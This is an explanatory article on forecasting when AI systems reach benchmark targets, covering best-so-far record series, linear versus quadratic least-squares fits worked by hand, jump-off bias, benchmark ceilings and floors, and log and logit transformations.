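# Linear and Quadratic Extrapolation of AI Benchmark Scores: Fitting the Curves, Comparing Them and Dating a Target

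## Benchmarks, record scores and trend curves

Trend extrapolation is a common way to forecast when AI systems will reach a given level of performance. A forecaster takes the best score any system had reached on a test by each date, fits a curve to these record scores, and extends the curve until it reaches the target. The forecast date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In an early 2026 forecast on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which rates AI models on a scale from 0 to 100, a quadratic curve reached the target in August 2026, while a straight line fitted to the same scores reached it in December 2027.

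A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Newer benchmarks often give the model a computer and a task, such as repairing a piece of software, then grade the result with automatic checks or another AI model. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from 2024 and 2026 can be compared and plotted against time.

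A score still depends partly on luck. Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works at a computer's command line, has 66 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If a model could solve half of all tasks of that kind, its score on a random draw of 66 would typically be about six percentage points away from 50%. With 1,000 questions, the size of HLE-Diamond, the typical error would be about 1.6 points. Artificial Analysis runs each Terminal-Bench task three times, which reduces the effect of luck between attempts but not of luck in the choice of tasks.

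Percentage scores also have a floor and a ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. It separates models only while their scores are somewhere in between, and models now pass through that range quickly. Few single benchmarks therefore yield a series long enough to show a trend, so forecasters tend to use broader measures.

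### Three measures of general capability

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each category counts for a quarter of the score, and each benchmark for 5% to 15%. One of the most heavily weighted is AA-Briefcase, in which the model works through the files of a business project lasting several weeks. Its result is an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players, which Artificial Analysis converts to the index's scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A point on the index therefore doesn't correspond to one percent of questions. Scores from different versions of the index should not be combined in one series, because the tests change between versions. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports a top score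 of 51 on version 4.0, which averaged ten benchmarks. The company's *AI Trends* page charts progress over time with a separate Progress Index, which estimates each model's general ability statistically from many tests.

Epoch AI, a research group, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of work by Ho and colleagues. The method gives each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve turns these numbers into predicted scores, and the fitting procedure adjusts all of them together until the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible. A model that nobody has run on a hard benchmark can still get a rating from its results on easier ones. According to Epoch AI, the current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and leaves out any model with fewer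 than four scores. Epoch AI also rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and allows for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers.

The ECI has no upper limit. Its scale places Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The statistical framework in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains no assumption about how capability changes over time. If it did, a straight trend in the scores might only reflect that assumption. All the ratings come from one joint fit, so new results can shift the scores of old models as well, as can a new method such as the Bayesian model that Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists for November 2026.

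The third measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 50% success. METR, a research group, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which that curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. In the original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Because the horizon grows exponentially, forecasters usually fit their curves to its logarithm.

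A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

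This measure also has a ceiling, though a less visible one. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 task suite, and has conceded that the suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail (METR, 2026). On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new round adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

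### Building the best-so-far series

A best-so-far series lists each score that beat every earlier score on the same benchmark, along with its date. To build one, the forecaster sorts the models by release date and keeps only those that score strictly higher than every earlier model. If two models share a release date, as OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did in September 2024, only the higher score can enter the series.

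The table applies the procedure to twelve leading models of 2025, using ECI scores from Epoch AI. The starting record is 144.03, the score of an early preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Release date (2025) | Model | ECI score | Score to beat | In the series? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | o3 | 146.76 | 144.03 | Yes |
| June 10 | o3-pro | 148.75 | 146.76 | Yes |
| June 17 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 146.18 | 148.75 | No |
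| July 9 | Grok 4 | 147.42 | 148.75 | No |
| August 7 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 148.75 | Yes |
| September 29 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.42 | 150.00 | No |
| October 7 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.33 | 150.00 | Yes |
| November 13 | GPT-5.1 | 150.25 | 150.33 | No |
| November 18 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 150.33 | Yes |
| November 24 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | 153.99 | No |
| December 11 | GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.99 | No |
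| December 17 | Gemini 3 Flash | 152.88 | 153.99 | No |

The procedure keeps five of the twelve models as records. In the full data set, which runs from December 2021 to December 2025, it keeps 17 of 149.

Forecasters discard this much data because they want to know when *any* system will reach the target. Developers release small, cheap models alongside large ones. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 (ECI 150.00) and GPT-5 nano (139.77) on the same day. A curve fitted to all models would drop whenever companies released more small ones, even though the best available system was no worse.

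Keeping only record scores leaves few points to fit a curve to. Seventeen points over four years is not many, and a forecaster who starts from a newer benchmark may have six or seven. Record scores can also only rise, so the series cannot show a decline, and a stall appears only as a gap between points. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 set a record of 125.80 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.57 almost a year later. In early February 2024, a forecaster's latest point would have been eleven months old, and a curve fitted to the points would not have reflected the lack of progress since then.

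Record scores also depend partly on luck. Suppose ten models are equally capable, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, about 1.5 points above the models' true level, and the series keeps that score as the record. A later model that is slightly better but has only average luck will score below the record and be left out of the series. In the table, GPT-5.1 missed the series by 0.08 points, but Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for it ran from 148.79 to 152.00, so it could easily have ranked above GPT-5 Pro. Without GPT-5 Pro in the data, GPT-5.1 would have taken its place with almost the same score, 37 days later.

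The uncertainty can be far larger for the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 with an estimate of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit on its estimated ability. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction and saw little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The strict-record rule still counts a 10% gain as a new point.

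How much this harms a forecast depends on where in the series the lucky scores fall. If every record were too high by the same amount, the whole curve would shift upward without changing its slope, but the errors are rarely so even. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the newest points are the least certain, and one lucky result at the end can make a steady trend look like an accelerating one. The ECI is less certain about early models. Its interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, a record from January 2022, runs from 94 to 127, compared with 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro. The slope therefore depends a good deal on early points whose true values could be far from those plotted.

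### Choices that change the series

Two forecasters can build different series from the same benchmark, partly because scores can be dated by the model's release or by the test. METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its results on February 3, 2026, eleven weeks after the model's release, and DeepSeek-V3 six months after its release. Most forecasts are about when a capable enough system will exist, which calls for release dates. Test dates are useful for predicting when somebody will publish the result. Release dates can also require judgment. Epoch AI's table, for example, gives April 9, 2025 as the date of a Gemini preview that it labels "Mar 2025". Because testing lags, the recent end of a series is always provisional, and a missing record there flattens the curve where a forecaster is looking for signs of acceleration. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable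 models, and for a time it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a measurement.

Many current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they compute before answering, so one model can have several scores. Both Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis keep the highest, which suits questions about what any system can do at any price much better than questions about affordable systems. The setting can also differ between measures. In the data Epoch AI assembled, the ECI entry for GPT-5 is at the "high" setting and the time-horizon entry is at "medium". A forecaster who switches settings partway through a series will record a jump caused by the switch rather than by a new model.

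Test conditions also differ in the tools they allow. The Artificial Analysis index lets models use tools, including running code, on AA-Briefcase but not on HLE-Diamond. METR runs each model in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps, and picks the scaffold after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. Its results measure the model and scaffold together. A best-so-far series should use scores from one published procedure and exclude figures from a developer's launch announcement when the conditions differ.

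Using one procedure throughout includes using one version of the measure. METR originally estimated time horizons of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. It later enlarged its task suite and, in March 2026, corrected a statistical error. Lee then reported about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Because GPT-4's estimate fell while GPT-5's rose, the trend between the two models is now steeper.

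Unreleased models are harder to track because outsiders see their scores only occasionally. METR's time-horizon page covers public models, but for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal results, including scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main finding that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were included. He adds that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in the spring followed by the old rate of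 progress.

That seems a good reason to include internal scores when they exist, but it works only if they are available for the whole series. If they are included only at the recent end, they raise the scores there, and the curve bends upward partly because the inclusion rule has changed. Epoch AI's historical data have a mild version of the reverse problem. The first three of the 17 records come from models that their developers never released (Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG), while the later records all come from models that the public could use.

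Finally, the forecaster has to decide what counts as a data point. The usual choice is one point per record, with equal weight for each. But records come in bursts. Epoch AI's series has five in the nearly 27 months before Claude 3 Opus and twelve in the 21 months that begin with it, so the later period dominates any fitted curve. The alternative is a daily step line, which enters the current record once for each day it stands. GPT-4 then contributes 352 points instead of one, which flattens the curve, as a long period without a new record should. But those points all repeat one measurement, and software that treats them as independent will greatly overstate the certainty of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used strict records by default and three other preparations as checks, and its broad conclusions held under all four.

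### The line, the quadratic and the target date

The forecaster then fits a curve to the series. A linear fit is the straight line closest to the data. It has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a slope, and it implies that scores rise by the same amount every year. A quadratic fit adds a third number, the curvature, which lets the yearly gain change at a steady rate. Progress speeds up if the curvature is positive and slows down if it is negative. If the curvature is zero, the quadratic fit is a straight line.

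The usual way to find the closest curve is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. A residual is the observed score minus the curve's score for that date. For the five records in the table, the best straight line is at about 151.7 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. That model scored 150.3, so its residual is −1.4. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the line, with a residual of +1.0.

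The target date is the date at which a fitted curve reaches a chosen score. The line through these five records climbs about 10 points a year and reaches 160 in late July 2026, while the quadratic reaches it in early April. The records span only seven months, which is too short to base a plan on either date, but the gap between the dates has the same source as the one in the Artificial Analysis forecast. The two curves are never more than half a point apart on the day of any record, because both are fitted to those points. Extrapolation is the use of a fitted curve outside the range of dates or scores that produced it. When the curves are extrapolated past the last record, the small bend in the quadratic keeps adding to its slope, and there are no further points to correct it.

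## Fitting the line and the quadratic, and reading off the date

With only a few records, a forecaster can do both fits by hand. In this invented example, which uses whole numbers to keep the arithmetic short, the record on an index with no upper limit was 9 on January 1, 2024, and rose at half-year intervals to 14, 18, 26 and, on January 1, 2026, 43. The forecaster wants to know when a system will score 90.

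Let u be the time in half-years, counted from the middle record. The five records then fall at u = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

### Least squares by hand

Fitting a straight line a + bu by least squares means finding the a and b that give the smallest sum of squared residuals. Squaring stops positive and negative residuals from canceling out. It also gives large misses more weight, so a miss of 5 points adds as much to the sum as 25 misses of one point.

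At the minimum, no small change in a or b can reduce the sum, so the residuals must add up to zero, and so must the products of each residual and its value of u. Because the values of u also add up to zero here, each of these two conditions determines one of the coefficients, a or b.

- The level a is the average score, 110 / 5 = 22.
- The slope b is the sum of u times the score, divided by the sum of u². The top is (−2 × 9) + (−1 × 14) + (0 × 18) + (1 × 26) + (2 × 43) = 80, and the bottom is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so b = 8.

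The linear fit is therefore 22 + 8u, which climbs 8 points per half-year, or 16 a year.

The quadratic a + bu + cu² has one more condition, that the residuals multiplied by u² add up to zero. The slope is still 8, and the other two conditions become

5a + 10c = 110
10a + 34c = 248

Here 10 is the sum of u², 34 is the sum of u⁴, and 248 is the sum of each score times its u². The first equation gives a = 22 − 2c. Putting that into the second gives 14c = 28, so c = 2 and a = 18. The quadratic fit is 18 + 8u + 2u².

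| Date | u | Record | Line | Residual | Quadratic | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | −2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 10 | −1 |
| July 2024 | −1 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| January 2025 | 0 | 18 | 22 | −4 | 18 | 0 |
| July 2025 | 1 | 26 | 30 | −4 | 28 | −2 |
| January 2026 | 2 | 43 | 38 | 5 | 42 | 1 |

The line's residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as usually happens when a straight line is fitted to points that bend upward. The quadratic misses no score by more than 2 points, but it can always fit at least as closely as the line because it has an extra adjustable coefficient.

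The slope is the same in both fits only because the records are evenly spaced, which leaves u and u² uncorrelated. Penn State's statistics course *Multicollinearity & Other Regression Pitfalls* shows the same thing with made-up data, where a coefficient stays at −1.625 whether or not the fit includes a second, uncorrelated variable. Real records come at uneven intervals, so the two slopes usually differ somewhat.

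### Solving for the target

The line reaches 90 when 22 + 8u = 90, which gives u = 8.5. The last record is at u = 2, so the wait is 6.5 half-years, or 3.25 years, and the target date is the start of April 2029.

For the quadratic, 18 + 8u + 2u² = 90 simplifies to u² + 4u − 36 = 0. The solution is u = −2 + √40, or about 4.32. That is 1.16 years after the last record, around March 1, 2027. The two curves were 4 points apart on the day of the last record, and their target dates are 25 months apart.

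For any target T, the formulas are

Line: u = (T − a) / b
Quadratic: u = (−b + √(b² + 4c(T − a))) / (2c)

Each curve has its own a and b. The quadratic equation also has a solution with a minus sign before the square root. In the example, that solution falls in late 2020, where the curve slopes downward before the first record. The plus sign always gives the date when the curve rises past the target. If c is very close to zero, the formula divides one tiny number by another, and rounding errors can make the result inaccurate. The equivalent form 2(T − a) / (b + √(b² + 4c(T − a))) avoids this, and at c = 0 it becomes the formula for the line.

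The gap between the dates depends heavily on the target.

| Target | Line: years after last record | Quadratic: years after last record | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 3.25 | 1.16 | 2.09 |
| 170 | 8.25 | 2.47 | 5.78 |
| 330 | 18.25 | 4.32 | 13.93 |

The line rises by 16 points every year, but the quadratic gets steeper, so each further point on it takes less time than the one before. Going from 170 to 330 points takes ten years on the line and less than two on the quadratic.

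Under the quadratic, the waiting time grows roughly with the square root of the distance to the target score. The fitted curve can be written as 10 + 2(u + 2)², which has its lowest value, 10, at u = −2. The time from that low point to a target T is √((T − 10) / 2) half-years. A score of 330 is four times as far above 10 as a score of 90, so it takes twice as long to reach from the low point. The square-root rule is only approximate when the wait is counted from the last record, and it works best for distant targets. Over short distances, the quadratic is close to a straight line with the same slope as the curve at the last record, so the choice between the curves matters much less for a target just above the current record than for one several times as high.

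### The line starts behind the latest record

The line is at 38 on January 1, 2026, when the record is 43. It doesn't reach 43 until late April, almost four months later. This lag accounts for about 0.3 years of the gap between the target dates for a score of 90, and the line's gentler slope accounts for the other 1.8 years.

People who forecast death rates call this problem jump-off bias. Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data*, measured its effect on forecasts of life expectancy at age 65 in eight European countries. They fitted a standard model to data up to a given year, then started the forecast from either the model's own value for that year or the observed one. Starting from the observed value cut the average error one year ahead from 0.28 to 0.12 years of life, and the error five years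 ahead from 0.38 to 0.22. The improvement was largest in the UK, where life expectancy had recently been rising faster than before. In Belgium, where the model's recent errors averaged almost zero, starting from the model's own value gave more accurate forecasts.

That suggests lifting the line by 5 points to pass through the latest record, which brings the target date forward to 2.94 years after that record. But a record is a riskier starting point than a national death rate, because it is often partly luck. Stoeldraijer and colleagues also tried averaging the last few observations. A five-year average gave the steadiest forecasts from one update to the next, but the error one year ahead rose to 0.19. In the invented series, the last two residuals are −4 and 5. Lifting the line by their average, half a point, moves the target date by 11 days.

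Marathon records are a real example of the late start. Downey (2023), in *Another step toward a two-hour marathon*, fitted a line to the men's record speed since 1970. Kelvin Kiptum had just run 2:00:35, taking 34 seconds off the record, and another improvement of about that size would have broken two hours. The line put the two-hour marathon in 2033, plus or minus six years. The last three records all lay above the line, so part of the ten-year wait was the time the line took to reach speeds already run. Downey noticed this and preferred the early end of the range. Using only the records since 1998 moved the forecast to 2032, plus or minus five years.

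Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London on April 26, 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Kenya's Sabastian Sawe is first person to run sub-2-hour marathon to win* (2026). That date was before either range began. The late start was probably not the only reason for the miss, since Sawe took 65 seconds off the record in one race and a smooth curve can't predict a jump like that.

Something similar happened with METR's time horizon. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Traced back to February 2026, that trend gives about 6 hours, half of Claude Opus 4.6's estimate that month. The trend would not have reached that estimate until late summer. But 6 hours is just inside the wide uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6, so the apparent lag could be partly measurement error.

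Some forecasters deal with the lag by fitting the line to recent records only. The slope can then depend heavily on the starting date. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days for the whole record since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, and five doublings would take that to about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Those five doublings would take 2.7 years at the 196-day rate, 1.8 years at the 131-day rate and 1.2 years at the 89-day rate. Some of the difference between the rates comes from the tasks, because the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's older task suite.

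In the invented series, a line fitted to the last three records reaches 90 after 1.94 years, between the dates given by the line fitted to all five records and by the quadratic. It allows for a change of pace without assuming that the pace will keep rising, but it is based on only three points, and the forecaster has to justify leaving out the two earlier records.

### When the quadratic turns down

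If progress has been slowing, the curvature is negative, and the quadratic has a peak. Its date and height are

Date of the peak: u = −b / (2c)
Score at the peak: a − b² / (4c)

Suppose the gains in the example had come in the opposite order, so that the records were 9, 26, 34, 38 and 43. The series starts and ends at the same scores as before, but the linear fit is now 30 + 8u and the quadratic fit is 34 + 8u − 2u². The quadratic peaks at a score of 42 at u = 2, the day of the last record, so it never reaches 90, or even the 43 that a system has already scored. The target-date formula contains the square root of −384, and a spreadsheet will return an error.

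The peak is often harder to spot than this. The University of Notre Dame's *Nonlinear Relationships* notes that a polynomial's bends can occur outside the observed data. With the same average score and slope but a curvature of −0.5, the quadratic would still be rising at the last record and would peak three years later at 63. A plot that stopped at the last record would show only a gentle bend.

A best-so-far series cannot fall, so the downward half of the curve cannot describe it. The negative curvature is evidence that progress slowed during the period covered by the records, but it is much weaker evidence that no system will ever score 90, because every quadratic with negative curvature has a peak, whether or not later scores keep rising.

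Epoch AI avoided the peak in its study of acceleration by requiring the curvature to be zero or positive. When the records bend downward, least squares under that rule gives the straight line. That suits a study of acceleration, but it can hide a slowdown from a forecaster. In the reversed series, the line reaches 90 after 2.75 years. Its forecast also starts too high this time, at 46 when the record is 43. Systems gained only 9 points in the last year of that series, and at that pace the remaining 47 would take more than five years.

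### Checking the curves before using the date

The first practical step is to center the time variable, which means subtracting the average date from every date before fitting. The middle record of the example is at the average date, so u is already centered. If the forecaster enters calendar years instead, such as 2024.5 for July 2024, the same quadratic becomes

32,772,618 − 32,384x + 8x²

where x is the year. The coefficient −32,384 is the curve's slope in the year zero, which is of no use to anyone. The large numbers also have to cancel almost perfectly to give a score of 18 in 2025. Rounding −32,384 to −32,380 changes that score by 8,100 points.

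Centering does not change the fitted curve. Penn State demonstrates this with data from 30 people, fitting a quadratic to the amount of an immune protein in their blood against their maximal oxygen uptake. Centering reduced the correlation between oxygen uptake and its square from 0.995 to 0.219. The curvature was −0.536 both times, and the fit was equally good. But the slope coefficient changed from 88.3, the slope at zero oxygen uptake, to 34.0, the slope at the average uptake in the data. Its standard error fell from 16.5 to 1.69. The documentation for NumPy, a widely used Python library, recommends subtracting the mean when its polynomial-fitting function warns of a numerically unreliable result.

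The zero point also affects how to read published coefficients. Epoch AI counts time in years from the first record. In those units the example's quadratic is 10 + 8t². It has no slope term because the curve is flat on the day of the first record, but the score rises at an increasing rate after that.

The next step is to plot both curves over the points and extend the plot to the later of the two target dates. The plot will show whether the line passes well below or above the latest record and whether the quadratic turns down before the target. It will also show most mistakes in entering dates.

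Finally, the forecaster should write down each curve's present value and yearly slope. This is easier if the forecaster measures time from the last record. If w is the number of years since then, the line is 38 + 16w and the quadratic is 42 + 32w + 8w². In each formula, the first number is the present value and the coefficient of w is the present yearly slope. The quadratic's slope at any later date is 32 + 16w.

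| | Line | Quadratic | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on January 1, 2026 | 38 | 42 | 43 |
| Points per year on that date | 16 | 32 | 25 over the last year, 34 over the last half-year |
| Points per year on reaching 90 | 16 | 51 | not yet known |

These figures make both dates look less certain. The line's date requires progress to fall back to 16 points a year, after a year in which it was 25. The quadratic's date requires progress to reach 51 points a year by early 2027, which is 1.5 times the rate in the best half-year so far.

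The same check is useful for real data. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. A rise of 10 points takes 15 months at the earlier rate and 8 months at the later one. A straight line fitted to both periods would have a slope between the two rates, and a forecaster who wrote that slope down would see that it is lower than the recent rate.

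## How the scale and the ceiling of a score affect the fit

The invented index had no upper limit, so a curve could rise to any target. Most single benchmarks report a percentage, which usually follows an S-curve over time. The score rises slowly while models can answer only the easiest questions, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest are left. If a forecaster fits a line or a quadratic to these scores, the target date depends heavily on which part of the S the records cover.

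The statistical framework in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has this shape built in. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

100 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the questions are closer together in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the capability of the best models grows at a steady rate, the record on each benchmark follows an S-curve through time. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on the scale used in the paper. At that rate, a benchmark with α = 4 would go from 10% to 90% in two years, and one with α = 8 in a single year.

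### Three stretches of one S-curve

The simplest S-curve of this kind is the logistic 100 / (1 + e^(−t)), with t measured in steps of equal length. For the benchmark with α = 4, a step would be about five and a half months. At whole steps from t = −4 to t = 4, the scores are 1.8, 4.7, 11.9, 26.9, 50, 73.1, 88.1, 95.3 and 98.2. The curve passes 90 at t = 2.2 and 99 at t = 4.6.

Suppose three forecasters each see five of these scores, with no measurement error, and fit both curves by least squares. The waits in the table are counted in steps from the last score each forecaster has seen.

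| Scores seen | Curvature | Target | True wait | Quadratic | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = −4 to 0 (1.8 to 50) | 3.4 | 90 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| t = −2 to 2 (11.9 to 88.1) | 0 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| t = 0 to 4 (50 to 98.2) | −3.4 | 99 | 0.6 | never | already passed |

The first forecaster sees the lower half of the S, where each gain is larger than the one before. The quadratic fits these scores to within one point, but the wait it predicts is 40% too short, because it keeps getting steeper while the real curve starts to level off. When the true score is 90, the quadratic is at about 122.5. The line predicts a wait that is 80% too long, and it starts at −4.6, a score no model can get.

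For the second forecaster, the slow start and the slow finish cancel out, so the best-fitting quadratic has no curvature and coincides with the line. Both reach a target of 90 only slightly too early. But their agreement is not evidence that either is right. They reach 99 about half a step after the last score, while the true wait is 2.6 steps.

The third forecaster's quadratic peaks at 98.0, shortly before the last score, so it never reaches 99. The line passes 99 half a step before the last score, when the real score was about 97, and reaches 104.6 by the last score.

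The underlying capability rises at the same steady rate in all three cases. The curvature is positive, zero or negative only because of where the scores lie on the S-curve. A forecaster who finds positive curvature in a series of scores below 50% therefore can't conclude that progress is speeding up, since steady progress would produce the same bend.

An average of several benchmarks, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, can hide this pattern. If some benchmarks start to rise as others level off, the average can climb in nearly a straight line for a long time. It will still flatten when the last benchmark approaches its ceiling, unless a new version of the index adds harder ones.

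### A benchmark near its floor

The Remote Labor Index shows how little can be learned from the first few points of an S-curve. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

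When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 3.75%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 4.17%. Those scores correspond to 6, 9 and 10 successes out of 240 projects. In July 2026, Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%. Claude Fable 5 still had the top score on September 7, according to Yanakiev's *Can AI agents replace freelancers* (2026).

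A forecaster in February 2026 would have done badly with either curve. A line from the first score to the third reaches between 6% and 7% in July. A quadratic through all three scores peaks below 5% in January and then falls, because the score rose by three projects in the first month and by only one after that. With so few successes, one or two projects more or fewer can change the sign of the curvature. Even growth at a constant percentage rate, based on the rise from 2.5% to 4.17%, would have given only about 9% in July.

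Some of the jump came from changes in the test conditions. The original agents could spend at most $30 on each project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5) and up to 24 hours, and added a second AI agent that criticized the work and sent it back for revision. The models also improved. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 under broadly the same new procedure, though with three times the budget.

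### Ceilings below 100%

A line with a positive slope eventually passes every score, and so does a quadratic with positive curvature, because neither formula has a term that could make it level off. In the first row of the table above, the quadratic passes 100 after 1.6 steps and the line after 4.8. A quadratic with negative curvature has a peak, but that peak is unrelated to the benchmark's maximum score.

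That maximum can be well below 100%. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly gets no credit, and if the question leaves out necessary information, even a perfect model can only guess. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its lower three tiers, so its ceiling there would have been about 57% if every error had kept a correct answer from getting credit. Such problems are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI had graded one newly reviewed benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

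A benchmark's ceiling is at least as high as the highest score so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the second version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, so at most about 2% of those questions can be impossible to get right. On a newer benchmark where the record is 30%, the scores alone can't rule out a ceiling well below 100%.

The forecaster can't tell where the ceiling is from the early part of the S, either. If the logistic in the example leveled off at 90 instead of 100, the first forecaster's five scores would run from 1.6 to 45 instead of 1.8 to 50. With real measurement error, nobody could tell the two series apart by their shape. Yet a system would score 90% after 2.2 steps if the ceiling were 100, and never if it were 90. The forecaster has to learn about the ceiling from the questions, for example from an audit of the answer key.

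Guessing can also raise the floor. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gives a score of about 25%. The S-curve is steepest halfway between the floor and the ceiling, at 62.5% if the ceiling is 100%, so a score of 55% on such a test is still in the part of the curve that bends upward.

### Fitting on a log or logit scale

A forecaster can also transform the scores, fit a line or quadratic to the transformed values, and convert the result back. The two most common transformations are the logarithm and the logit.

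A straight line through the logarithms of the scores means the scores grow exponentially. If ln(y) = a + bt, then y is multiplied by the same factor in each unit of time and doubles every ln(2)/b units. A quadratic through the logarithms, a + bt + ct², allows the growth rate to change. If c is positive, the doubling time keeps getting shorter and growth is faster than exponential, as some forecasters expect if AI speeds up its own development.

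The invented series from before (9, 14, 18, 26 and 43 at half-year intervals) shows how much this matters. The logarithms of those scores are 2.20, 2.64, 2.89, 3.26 and 3.76, and the same least-squares formulas give

Line: ln(y) = 2.949 + 0.3747u
Quadratic: ln(y) = 2.915 + 0.3747u + 0.0171u²

The line implies a doubling time of about 11 months. To date a target, the forecaster finds when the line reaches the target's logarithm, which is 4.50 for a score of 90. The table gives the waits in years after the last record.

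| Target | Line | Quadratic | Line through logs | Quadratic through logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.25 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| 330 | 18.25 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 2.02 |

For a target of 90, the linear and quadratic fits give dates 25 months apart on the original scale and three months apart on the log scale. Most of the curvature in the original quadratic is exponential growth, which becomes a straight line when the scores are converted to logarithms. The line fitted to the logarithms also reaches 330 a year and a half before the original quadratic does, because an exponential eventually overtakes any quadratic.

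Exponential growth has no ceiling, so it suits quantities such as the time horizon better than percentages. Percentages are usually converted to logits, ln(p / (100 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2, and 99% has 4.6. The logistic curve in the example becomes a straight line on this scale, and all three forecasters would have found the right date for either target. If a quadratic fitted to the logits still bends upward, the scores are rising faster than a logistic curve would predict.

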